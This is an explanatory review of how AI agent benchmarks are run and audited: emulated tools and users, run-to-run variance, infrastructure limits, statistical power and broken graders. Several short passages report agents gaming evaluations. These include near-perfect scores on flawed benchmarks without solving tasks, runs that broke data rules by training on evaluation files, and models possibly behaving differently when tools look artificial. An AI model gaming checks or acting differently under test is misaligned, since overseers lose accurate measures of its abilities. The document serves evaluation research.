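ToolEmu, introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024), tests agents for dangerous behaviour by having GPT-4 imitate their tools. The tests covered 36 sets of high-stakes tools in 144 cases, and a language model judged whether the agent had done something risky. Human reviewers concluded that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world. These results come from an early generation of models. The method can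 find dangerous actions without harming anyone, but its failure rate doesn't predict how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary use, because the designers chose risky situations. A model may also notice that the tools are artificial and behave differently.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared emulated tools with real ones on 158 requests. Agents scored much lower when GPT-4o imitated the tools than when they used the real ones. GPT-4o was especially poor at imitating failed calls. Its replies averaged 5.9 out of 10 for calls that had worked on the real service and 2.1 for calls that had failed. This matters because an agent that never sees a realistic error has little reason to correct its call.

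The researchers then trained a smaller model on about 95,000 pairs of calls and replies, mostly from real services. It scored 8.3 on failed calls, and agents did about as well with it as with the real tools. The experiment excluded lost connections and similar faults, so it shows only that the model can imitate services that are running normally.

### Similar rankings, wrong scores

An imperfect simulation may be enough to tell which agent is better. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 50 tasks. C-World, originally called ToolGym, offers 5,571 real tools from applications such as Gmail and GitHub, and a simulator called the World Engine. To simulate a call, a language model receives the tool's format, notes on how similar tools behave and a log of earlier calls in the session.

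They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for opposite ones. If d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 - 6 × (d_1² + ... + d_n²) / (n × (n² - 1))

Xi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.883 between simulated and real execution. However, they published two live rankings, one from the agent's first turn and one from the whole run, in which a second copy of the model plans the work and gives feedback.

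| Model | Live rank, first turn | Live rank, whole run | Simulated rank | Completeness out of 10, live / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.4 / 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.7 / 8.6 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 / 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 / 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2.6 / 5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3.4 / 6.6 |
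| GLM-4.6V | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 / 5.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.1 / 2.9 |

The reported Spearman correlation of 0.883 is between the simulated ranks and the first-turn ranks. For the whole run, the correlation is only 0.60, and two random orderings of nine models would agree at least that well about one time in twenty. The World Engine therefore seems to predict which models start well, but the evidence that it predicts success on long tasks is much weaker. GPT-5.2, for example, ranked third with simulated tools but seventh in the live runs, where it often gave up early.

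The scores differ even more. Completeness measures how much of the request the agent fulfilled. Every model scored 1.8 to 4.9 points higher on it with simulated tools than with live ones, assuming that both sets of figures use the same ten-point scale, as they appear to. GPT-4o's imitation of tools instead made agents look worse, so an evaluator can't assume that a simulation errs in a particular direction.

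Such errors can leave rankings unchanged. Suppose agents A, B and C complete 90%, 75% and 60% of tasks with simulated tools that always work. With the real tools, an outage ruins a third of the tasks whatever the agent does, so the true rates are 60%, 50% and 40%. The rankings are identical and ρ = 1, but every simulated score is one and a half times the true one. A company using the simulated scores would correctly pick A as the best of the three, but if it required an 80% success rate, it would wrongly approve A.

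The ranking can change too if the simulation's errors affect some agents more than others. An agent that recovers unusually well from outages gets no credit for it when the simulated tools never fail.

### Users imitated by a language model

In conversational benchmarks such as *τ-bench*, the simulated customer has to improvise when the agent asks about something its instructions don't cover. If the agent offers a flight on June 4, the customer might accept it even though the grader checks for a booking on June 3.

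Estimates of how often simulated users make mistakes depend on what reviewers count. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, playing the user, departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations from *τ-bench*, for example by leaving out details, though these mistakes did not always make the task fail. Sierra counted only errors that could stop a correct agent from succeeding, such as an invented identity detail, and found them in 4 of 194 conversations in its banking test.

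In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) to be wrong. At that rate, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain an error if the errors were independent. Changing the simulator from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised the same agent's score from 39.2% to 44.5%. *J-tau* (2026), a similar Japanese benchmark, reports a much higher error rate. In one pairing of simulator and agent, 23.9% of conversations contained an error by the simulated user that affected the result. A language model reviewed those conversations, so some of the difference may come from the reviewer.

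Yao and colleagues argue that some of these mistakes are realistic, since real customers also approve products without checking the details. This is a reasonable defence of the conversations but not of the grading, because the expected database is based on a customer who follows the instructions.

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 *τ-bench* tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. The agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

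To measure the difference in success rates, the researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty. If group b contains n_b of the N tasks, and the agent's success rates are s_b with simulated users and h_b with people, then

error = (n_1/N) × |s_1 - h_1| + ... + (n_5/N) × |s_5 - h_5|

GPT-4o had the lowest error in the main results, 0.096, an average gap of 9.6 percentage points. But separate groups of people differed by 0.081, so much of GPT-4o's gap may be ordinary variation between customers. The newer GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.172. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a more realistic user.

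Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a 61% success rate on τ²-bench with people as the customers. The rate was 70% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, but 39% when the same model used a simulation method called PPol.

The kinds of failure also differ between simulated and real users. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents omitted information or got it wrong at a rate of 31.4% with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% for different groups of people. In the conversations with people, users caused 62.2% of failures. A developer who studied only simulated conversations might improve the agent's final messages and overlook how it handles a confused customer.

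### Replay and freeze records

A test with frozen tools is repeatable only if the prompt and grader also stay the same between runs. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attaches a freeze record to every result, listing the versions of the task, model, prompt, environment and grader, and how the random seeds were set. A program excludes trial runs and results with incomplete records. It admitted 930 results to the May release and excluded 1,184.

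The suite covers three environments and replays each one differently.

| Environment | What the suite replays |
|---|---|
| MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises | Summaries and statistics of the run |
| WebArena Verified, a set of self-hosted websites | The recorded sequence of events, with a frozen grader |
| SWE-Gym, a set of software repairs | The task, from a saved repository, environment and tests |

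A recorded sequence of events lets an evaluator inspect or regrade a run, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had clicked a different link. A saved repository lets evaluators test alternatives, because another agent can start from the same files and take any action.

The suite can also run web tasks live. In a separate experiment, Zhong and colleagues compared several controllers (programs that generate the agent's actions) in a clean setting and in a live setting under moderate stress. The order of the controllers reversed in all 12 comparisons, so a developer who tested only in the clean setting would have chosen the wrong one for stressed conditions. All 12 comparisons used the same web benchmark. Because the live setting also added stress, the result doesn't show that live tools alone would reverse a ranking.

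### When to use each

Frozen tools are the better choice for checking whether a new model, prompt or harness improves an agent, because the evaluator can hold everything else constant. They also suit tests of a single component, such as the search program in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Emulated tools are useful for searching broadly for dangerous actions, because evaluators can add a tool by writing little more than a description. They can then repeat the worrying cases in a self-hosted copy to rule out failures that occurred only because the emulator gave an unrealistic reply.

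Predicting how often an agent will succeed with real customers requires live tools and real people, or at least a simulation that includes outages, missing pages and confused users. An evaluator who can't run every task live can run a sample both live and in simulation and measure the difference in scores. This has to be done for each model because the difference can vary. In C-World, simulation raised Grok 4's completeness score by 4.9 points and GLM-4.6V's by 1.9. Subtracting the same amount from both would leave Grok ahead, even though GLM scored slightly higher with the real tools.

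## Repeated runs and the sources of variation in scores

An agent's score varies from run to run even when the evaluator keeps the tools, prompt and grader the same. The model's output is partly random, and a program can run out of memory on one attempt but not the next. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know how large these effects are, because the top systems on a leaderboard are often only two or three points apart.

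### The same agent, ten times over

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Each of the 12 configurations attempted every task ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

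The best and worst of a configuration's ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical round falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is more useful than the gap between the best and worst rounds, because that gap tends to grow as an evaluator adds rounds.

If scores from single rounds have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two equally good agents, each run for one round, would therefore score at least two points apart about a third of the time.

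At a temperature of 0, a model should always pick the most likely token, so every round should be identical. But the standard deviations for the six pairs of model and harness were still 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting, with three above 1.5, and the variation did not shrink for any pair. Servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which token is most likely. A temperature of 0 can also weaken the agent. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

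Variation between runs comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts and 52.9% on at least one, so about 37% had mixed results. The scores of the leading models of late 2026 probably vary less on this benchmark. If an agent solves 95% of 500 tasks on average and its attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score is at most about one percentage point.

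Scores can vary between runs without changing much of the ranking. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, eight agents completed three rounds each, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar averages changed places. The winner averaged six points more than the runner-up, a large enough gap to keep their order the same despite the variation.

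### How a small difference grows

An agent chooses each action after reading everything it has done so far, so a change in one step can affect every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that they first differed within the first 1% of the run. In one example at temperature 0, two attempts to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one agent planned to search for a particular piece of code, and the other planned to check the source code. The first agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

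The example shows how wording can lead to a different action, but the first difference between two runs may not decide the outcome. Almost any two runs differ in wording early on, even when both succeed. To find the decisive step, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each of several points in the same run and see where its chance of success changed.

The effect can be very large in long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench*, which tests office work in real business programs, Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the same personnel task three times.

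| Attempt | Points out of 28 | What the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | A grievance record, a staff transfer and a training programme |
| 2 | 19 | All the work in the personnel system, two expenses and three follow-up tasks |
| 3 | 0 | Nothing that earned credit |

The researchers call the moments that cause runs to diverge bifurcation points. At these points, an agent may have to decide which program to open first, how to read an unclear form, or whether to retry a failed step. If it spends 50 steps on a form it doesn't understand, it may have too few left for the other programs. In its best attempt, Sonnet failed the event-ticket part of the task but continued with the work that didn't depend on it.

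On the expense claim that Claude Opus 4.6 got almost right, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. If each had been run only once, either model could have come out far ahead.

Long tasks don't average out luck as a long exam does, because one early decision can affect many checkpoints. Suppose a task has 16 equally weighted checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of passing. If the checkpoints are independent, the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √16, or 0.125, and will usually be between 0.25 and 0.75. If one early decision settles all 16, the score is always 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is 0.5. Real tasks fall between these extremes.

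Shi and colleagues argue that the software can't explain the differences because it always started in the same state. That rules out records left over from earlier runs, but pages can still load at different speeds. They also chose these tasks to illustrate the problem. Over the whole benchmark, keeping the best of three attempts raised the average checkpoint score of four models by about eight points, which is substantial but much smaller than the differences in the examples.

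Luck seems to matter more when success depends on having a new idea than when it depends on routine engineering. Zhong and colleagues ran six of their AGENT4SCI tasks, in which an agent tries to improve a published scientific model, four times each. Gains from routine engineering were similar across runs. But on the PFDelta benchmark, a large gain required a new way of stating the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs.

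### What extra memory changes

Hardware can shift every run in a round in the same direction. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes how they traced the problem.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and immediately killed any container that exceeded it. A brief spike in memory could therefore end a run that was going well. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the recommended amount for a short time.

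The engineers then ran the benchmark in six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the three settings for which they give error rates.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Gain in success rate over the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The specification exactly | 5.8% | None |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points, which could be chance |
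| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2 points, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer hit an error had succeeded, those runs would account for only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest must have come from agents using methods the limit had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

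In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which describes statistically how several quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code of their own. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Both approaches work under a generous limit, so the choice of limit can affect which model scores higher.

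The lack of a statistically significant difference (p = 0.40) is weak evidence that scores stay the same up to three times the specification. A gain of about 2 points with that p-value implies a standard error of more than 2 points, so the true gain could be zero or several points. The stronger evidence for a turning point is that below it, errors fell faster than scores rose, and above it, they fell more slowly than scores rose.

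Extra memory improves scores less on tasks that need less of it. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, raising memory to five times the baseline improved the score by 1.54 points. The engineers also had the impression that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This rule is sensible when comparing scores from different organisations. An evaluator who runs both agents on the same machines has less reason to worry about hardware, though the chosen limit may still suit one agent better than the other.

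### Uncertainty about the choice of tasks

Repeating a benchmark shows how much the score varies on the same tasks. It can't show how the agent would have done on a different set of equally good tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance between runs

Suppose an agent scores 65% on 89 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and always gets the same result on each one. Its score would never change from round to round. But another 89 tasks would contain a different mix of ones it can and can't do, and the standard error from this task sampling is

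√(0.65 × 0.35 / 89) = 0.051

or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 55% to 75%.

Real agents get mixed results on some tasks, so part of the 5 points is run noise, which repetition can reduce. If r is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks and K is the number of attempts per task, the standard error becomes

√((0.65 × 0.35 / 89) × (r + (1 - r) / K))

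In public results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, r is between about 0.5 and 0.8. The table uses 0.65.

| Attempts per task | Standard error from run noise alone | Standard error including the choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |

If an evaluator makes five attempts at each task and reports only the variation between runs, the interval will be less than a third as wide as one that also accounts for the choice of tasks. More attempts at the same tasks barely help, because the standard error can't fall below 4.1 points without new tasks. Five attempts at 89 tasks take 445 runs, and one attempt at each of 445 different tasks would lower the standard error to 2.3 points. Evaluators still repeat tasks because writing and checking a new one usually costs far more than another run.

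Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for covering only the variation between runs. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the intervals are used to claim. A company that wants an agent for 89 specific jobs, and has tested it on those jobs, needs to know only this variation. The intervals must also account for the choice of tasks if they are used to claim that one agent is better at terminal work in general.

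Even the larger standard error may be too small, since it is calculated as if the tasks were an independent random sample. Designers choose tasks deliberately, and the tasks often come in clusters. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 software projects, so an agent that knows one project well can score higher on many tasks. Wang's calculations don't account for this clustering.

### How many rounds a comparison needs

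Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator wants 80% power to detect a 2-point difference between two systems, and will accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. If Δ is the difference and σ is the standard deviation between rounds, the number of rounds for each system is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

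The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the result is 8.8, so each system needs nine rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, that makes 9,000 runs for the two systems together. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of rounds, so detecting a one-point difference takes 36 rounds per system. These figures apply to a fixed set of tasks, so even 36 rounds can't show that the better system would also score higher on new tasks.

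Researchers rarely repeat their experiments this often. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 171 results for methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or harness. The new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of the results were averages over more than one run of the method, and none came with an estimate of the variance.

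Zeng and colleagues also ran seven such methods many times. Detecting a true lead of 3.4 points would take about five runs per method on a set of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With one run each, the best of four methods would score highest only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess. Comparing these methods takes more runs than comparing finished agents would, because each run of a method also produces a new prompt or set of notes, which vary in quality.

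A lead can be misleading even when it is larger than the noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks and found that adding a single instruction to the original agent typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Often the instruction only made answers match the format the grader required. After they fixed the graders and other faults, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs would have confirmed the original gains without revealing these faults.

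A few attempts may be too few to rank agents but enough to get a better product. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each result's score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairs of agent and model made 52 attempts each. The typical standard deviation within a pair was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairs' average scores. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts by each.

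Yet keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching from the worst pair to the best. The evaluators first had to discard ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, for breaking the rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. The improvements also depended heavily on the data. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the original.

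### Comparing agents task by task

Evaluators can learn more from the same runs by using a paired comparison, which means comparing two agents' results on each task instead of only their totals. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 66. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | They fail on similar tasks | They fail on different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 60 | 43 |
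| Only A solves | 0 | 17 |
| Only B solves | 6 | 23 |
| Neither solves | 34 | 17 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.4 points | 6.3 points |

An unpaired comparison ignores the overlap and gives a standard error of 6.8 points in both cases, so B's six-point lead looks like chance. The paired comparison shows that the lead is fairly convincing if B solves everything A does and six tasks more. If the agents succeed on very different tasks, the lead remains weak evidence. The general formula is

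Var(A - B) = Var(A) + Var(B) - 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, is large when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks.

Pairing works best together with repetition, because lucky and unlucky attempts make two agents look less alike than they are. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. An unpaired comparison of single rounds can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts reduces this minimum to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

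A reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0's public leaderboard data shows how much this variation affects rankings. It covered more than 52,000 runs by 26 agents, each a particular model in a particular harness. It repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the original 89, keeping all the attempts at a task together, and checked which differences between agents persisted. The 26 agents form 325 pairs. If all the agents were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 16 false differences, so the reanalysis also corrected for the number of comparisons.

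The difference in score between neighbours in the ranking was too small to distinguish from chance in 24 of the 25 pairs. The scores in places 5 to 13 were all between 62% and 67%. Treating every run as independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide and made many more differences appear significant.

The leaderboard is still useful. The data separated 77% of all pairs of agents, and neighbours are the pairs with the closest scores. Readers can use the ranking to tell a strong agent from a mediocre one, but usually not first place from second. Two neighbours with no clear difference between them aren't necessarily equally good, since 89 tasks may be too few to detect a difference.

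Changing the harness often changed a model's score by more than the gap between adjacent places on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5's scores in four harnesses differed by up to 15 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in two harnesses differed by 22. Gemini 3 Pro's scores in four harnesses differed by only 4 points. Leaderboard entries can also differ in hardware and settings, so these gaps may not be due entirely to the harness.

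### Matching the conditions

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the effect of a constant difference in hardware or software. If one laboratory uses strict memory limits and another uses none, their average scores can still differ after each has run the benchmark a hundred times.

To limit the effect of hardware on scores, Anthropic recommends that designers publish both the resources each task's container is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels are statistically indistinguishable. A ceiling of three times the specification met this test for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Published limits let other evaluators copy the setup, but outsiders can't control the servers that run a commercial model. Spreading runs over several days would average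 out some of the variation those servers cause.

Shared formats address differences in software. *Harbor Adapters*, by Shi and colleagues, describes how an evaluator normally has to write separate code for each combination of benchmark and agent, which would mean 1,760 connections for 80 benchmarks and 22 agents. With Harbor's common format, each benchmark and agent needs only one connection, for a total of 102.

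Converting a benchmark can shift its scores by several points, so the researchers run the same agent on the original and the Harbor version, usually three times each. They accept the conversion if the average scores agree within their standard errors.

This check catches large mistakes but can miss small ones. If rounds have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two three-round averages has a standard error of 1.2, so a real shift of two points could easily go undetected. For costly benchmarks, the researchers compare only a sample of tasks, such as 50 of the 300 in a multilingual version of SWE-bench, which makes the check even less sensitive. The check is also easier to pass on a noisy benchmark, because wider error margins are more likely to overlap.

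Tasks in a common format can also give different results on different computers. FeatureBench, a set of 200 programming tasks in Harbor, comes with solutions known to be correct. All 200 solutions passed in Docker, the usual software for running containers. On Modal, a cloud service, two failed, one because a download timed out and the other because a program crashed. No language model was involved, so the infrastructure alone lowered the score by one percentage point.

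*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that would require more of these checks. Every benchmark would have to declare the hardware it needs and include a few practice tasks with a scripted agent that is certain to solve them. If the scripted agent doesn't get full marks, the fault lies in the environment or the grader. Further tests check that a reset restores the starting state, that tasks running at the same time don't affect one another, and that the benchmark stays within its declared resources.

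CUBE also covers benchmarks whose tasks share a set of running services, such as WebArena's websites. Harbor gives each task its own container and had no version of WebArena or OSWorld when Lacoste and colleagues compared it with CUBE. But Harbor has been used at scale, while CUBE covered only nine benchmarks in March 2026. The CUBE proposal also includes no experiment on whether CUBE makes scores more repeatable, and its public registry lists a single memory figure for each benchmark, which is less information than Anthropic's experiment suggests evaluators need.

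### Calibrated limits and version numbers

Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's advice. Its developers first ran the tasks with far more memory, processing power and time than required, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Timeouts and errors are less common than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed a model's maximum length.

Limits that suit most models can restrict an unusual one. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum reply length. The developers had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies, so Sonnet 5's score may understate what it can do. Because the limits are generous, efficiency has little effect on scores, though it may matter to a company that pays for each run.

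The version number now tells evaluators what to do with their old results.

| Which number changes | Typical change | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | New tasks, prompts, tools or resource limits | Evaluators rerun the agents |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | A repaired grader | Evaluators regrade the saved runs |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Corrected documentation | Evaluators reuse the scores |

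Regrading saves a great deal of money because the agents don't have to work again, but evaluators have to keep the files each run produced. It also helps them distinguish an agent's progress from repairs to the grading. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose by one point from version 4.0 to version 4.1. If both scores come from the same runs, the increase is due entirely to the change in grading.

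The rule for reusing scores is less certain when the third number changes because a task now downloads a fixed version of outside software. If that software had already changed between two agents' runs, the agents worked in slightly different environments, and their old scores may not be comparable.

Calibration does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a score of 65% with one attempt per task has a standard error of almost 6 points. Opus 5.5's lead of 6.6 points over GPT-6 Astra might not hold on another set of tasks. The developers keep the results on Harbor's online hub, and a paired comparison of them could show whether the two agents failed on the same tasks.

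## Audits of benchmarks and transcripts

An audit checks whether a benchmark score means that the agent solved the tasks. Repeating the benchmark makes the score more precise, but if the grader accepts wrong answers, every repetition contains the same error. Auditors can test whether each task is solvable and whether the grader accepts correct work and rejects incorrect work. They can also read transcripts to find out how an agent reached its result.

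Grading errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of the tasks, and the grader wrongly rejects a share r of the completed ones and wrongly accepts a share a of the others. Then

reported score = p × (1 - r) + (1 - p) × a

Suppose an agent completes a fraction p = 0.60 of the tasks, and the grader rejects r = 0.10 of the completed tasks and accepts a = 0.15 of the others. The reported score is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. This matches the true completion rate, but a tenth of the passes are for tasks the agent didn't complete, and just as many completed tasks count as failures. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the grading works, and auditors have to check individual tasks and runs.

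### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from July 2025, turns task validity and outcome validity into specific checks. A third part covers reporting, such as whether developers state margins of error and known weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues began with 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They drew on faults that other researchers had documented, good practice from software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

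The checklist recommends checking that the evaluator clears leftover data before each task, that a known solution passes, and that the grader accepts different wordings of a correct answer. It also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing a task that looks easy, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

The researchers then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows the effects the researchers measured, including those in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they corrected with the checklist during its development.

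| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench*, airline tasks | On 38% of tasks, the correct result is an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | The agent is not fully isolated from the tests | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench, fast code for graphics processors | The tests vary too few properties of the input | Correctness overestimated by 31 points |
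| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model as judge | Overestimated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release | Underestimated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | The grader accepts weak evidence that an attack worked | Overestimated by about 33 points |

The figures in the last column measure different things. For KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues rechecked programs that an AI system had written, so the 31 points are an error in real results. The 38% for *τ-bench* is the score of an agent designed to do nothing. That is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, which shows a flaw in the benchmark, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o's score was 38 points too high. GPT-4o may often have left the database unchanged because it had read the rules and correctly refused the request.

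The 28-point figure for OSWorld may be too large. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so the agent would have lost 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of ten popular agent benchmarks, showed that an agent could get near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

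### Tasks that reject correct work

The *τ-bench* airline tasks that reward an agent for doing nothing can also be unfair to agents that do the work. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts from 13 models on the 50 tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the prompt, transcript and expected answer, without seeing the grade, and judged whether each run deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

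An audit of 50 airline customer-service tasks found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's rules. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Agents averaged 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% after the faulty tasks, exactly half of the total, were removed. Their average on the faulty tasks was therefore 1.6%, meaning they almost never passed one five times in a row. But the search for faults began with tasks that agents failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the score, and the researchers could have mistaken some hard, fair tasks for faulty ones. Such mistakes are less likely because the tasks were checked manually and an earlier audit by another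 team had found many of the same faults.

OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and decided to drop it, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

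OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

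If all of those tasks rejected correct work, no agent could legitimately score above about 70%, yet leading models have scored above 80%. This is partly because some broken tasks are too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, and an incomplete fix can pass weak tests. Agents may also know or find the original developer's fix, which passes even unreasonable tests.

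OpenAI had a reason to welcome these findings, because its GPT-5.5 had scored far below Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Pro. But five engineers reviewed each task in detail, which is strong evidence that the faults are real.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Scores can mislead for reasons other than faulty tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of web browsing, programming, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used language models to search transcripts for behaviour such as shortcuts, violations of instructions and tool errors, and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

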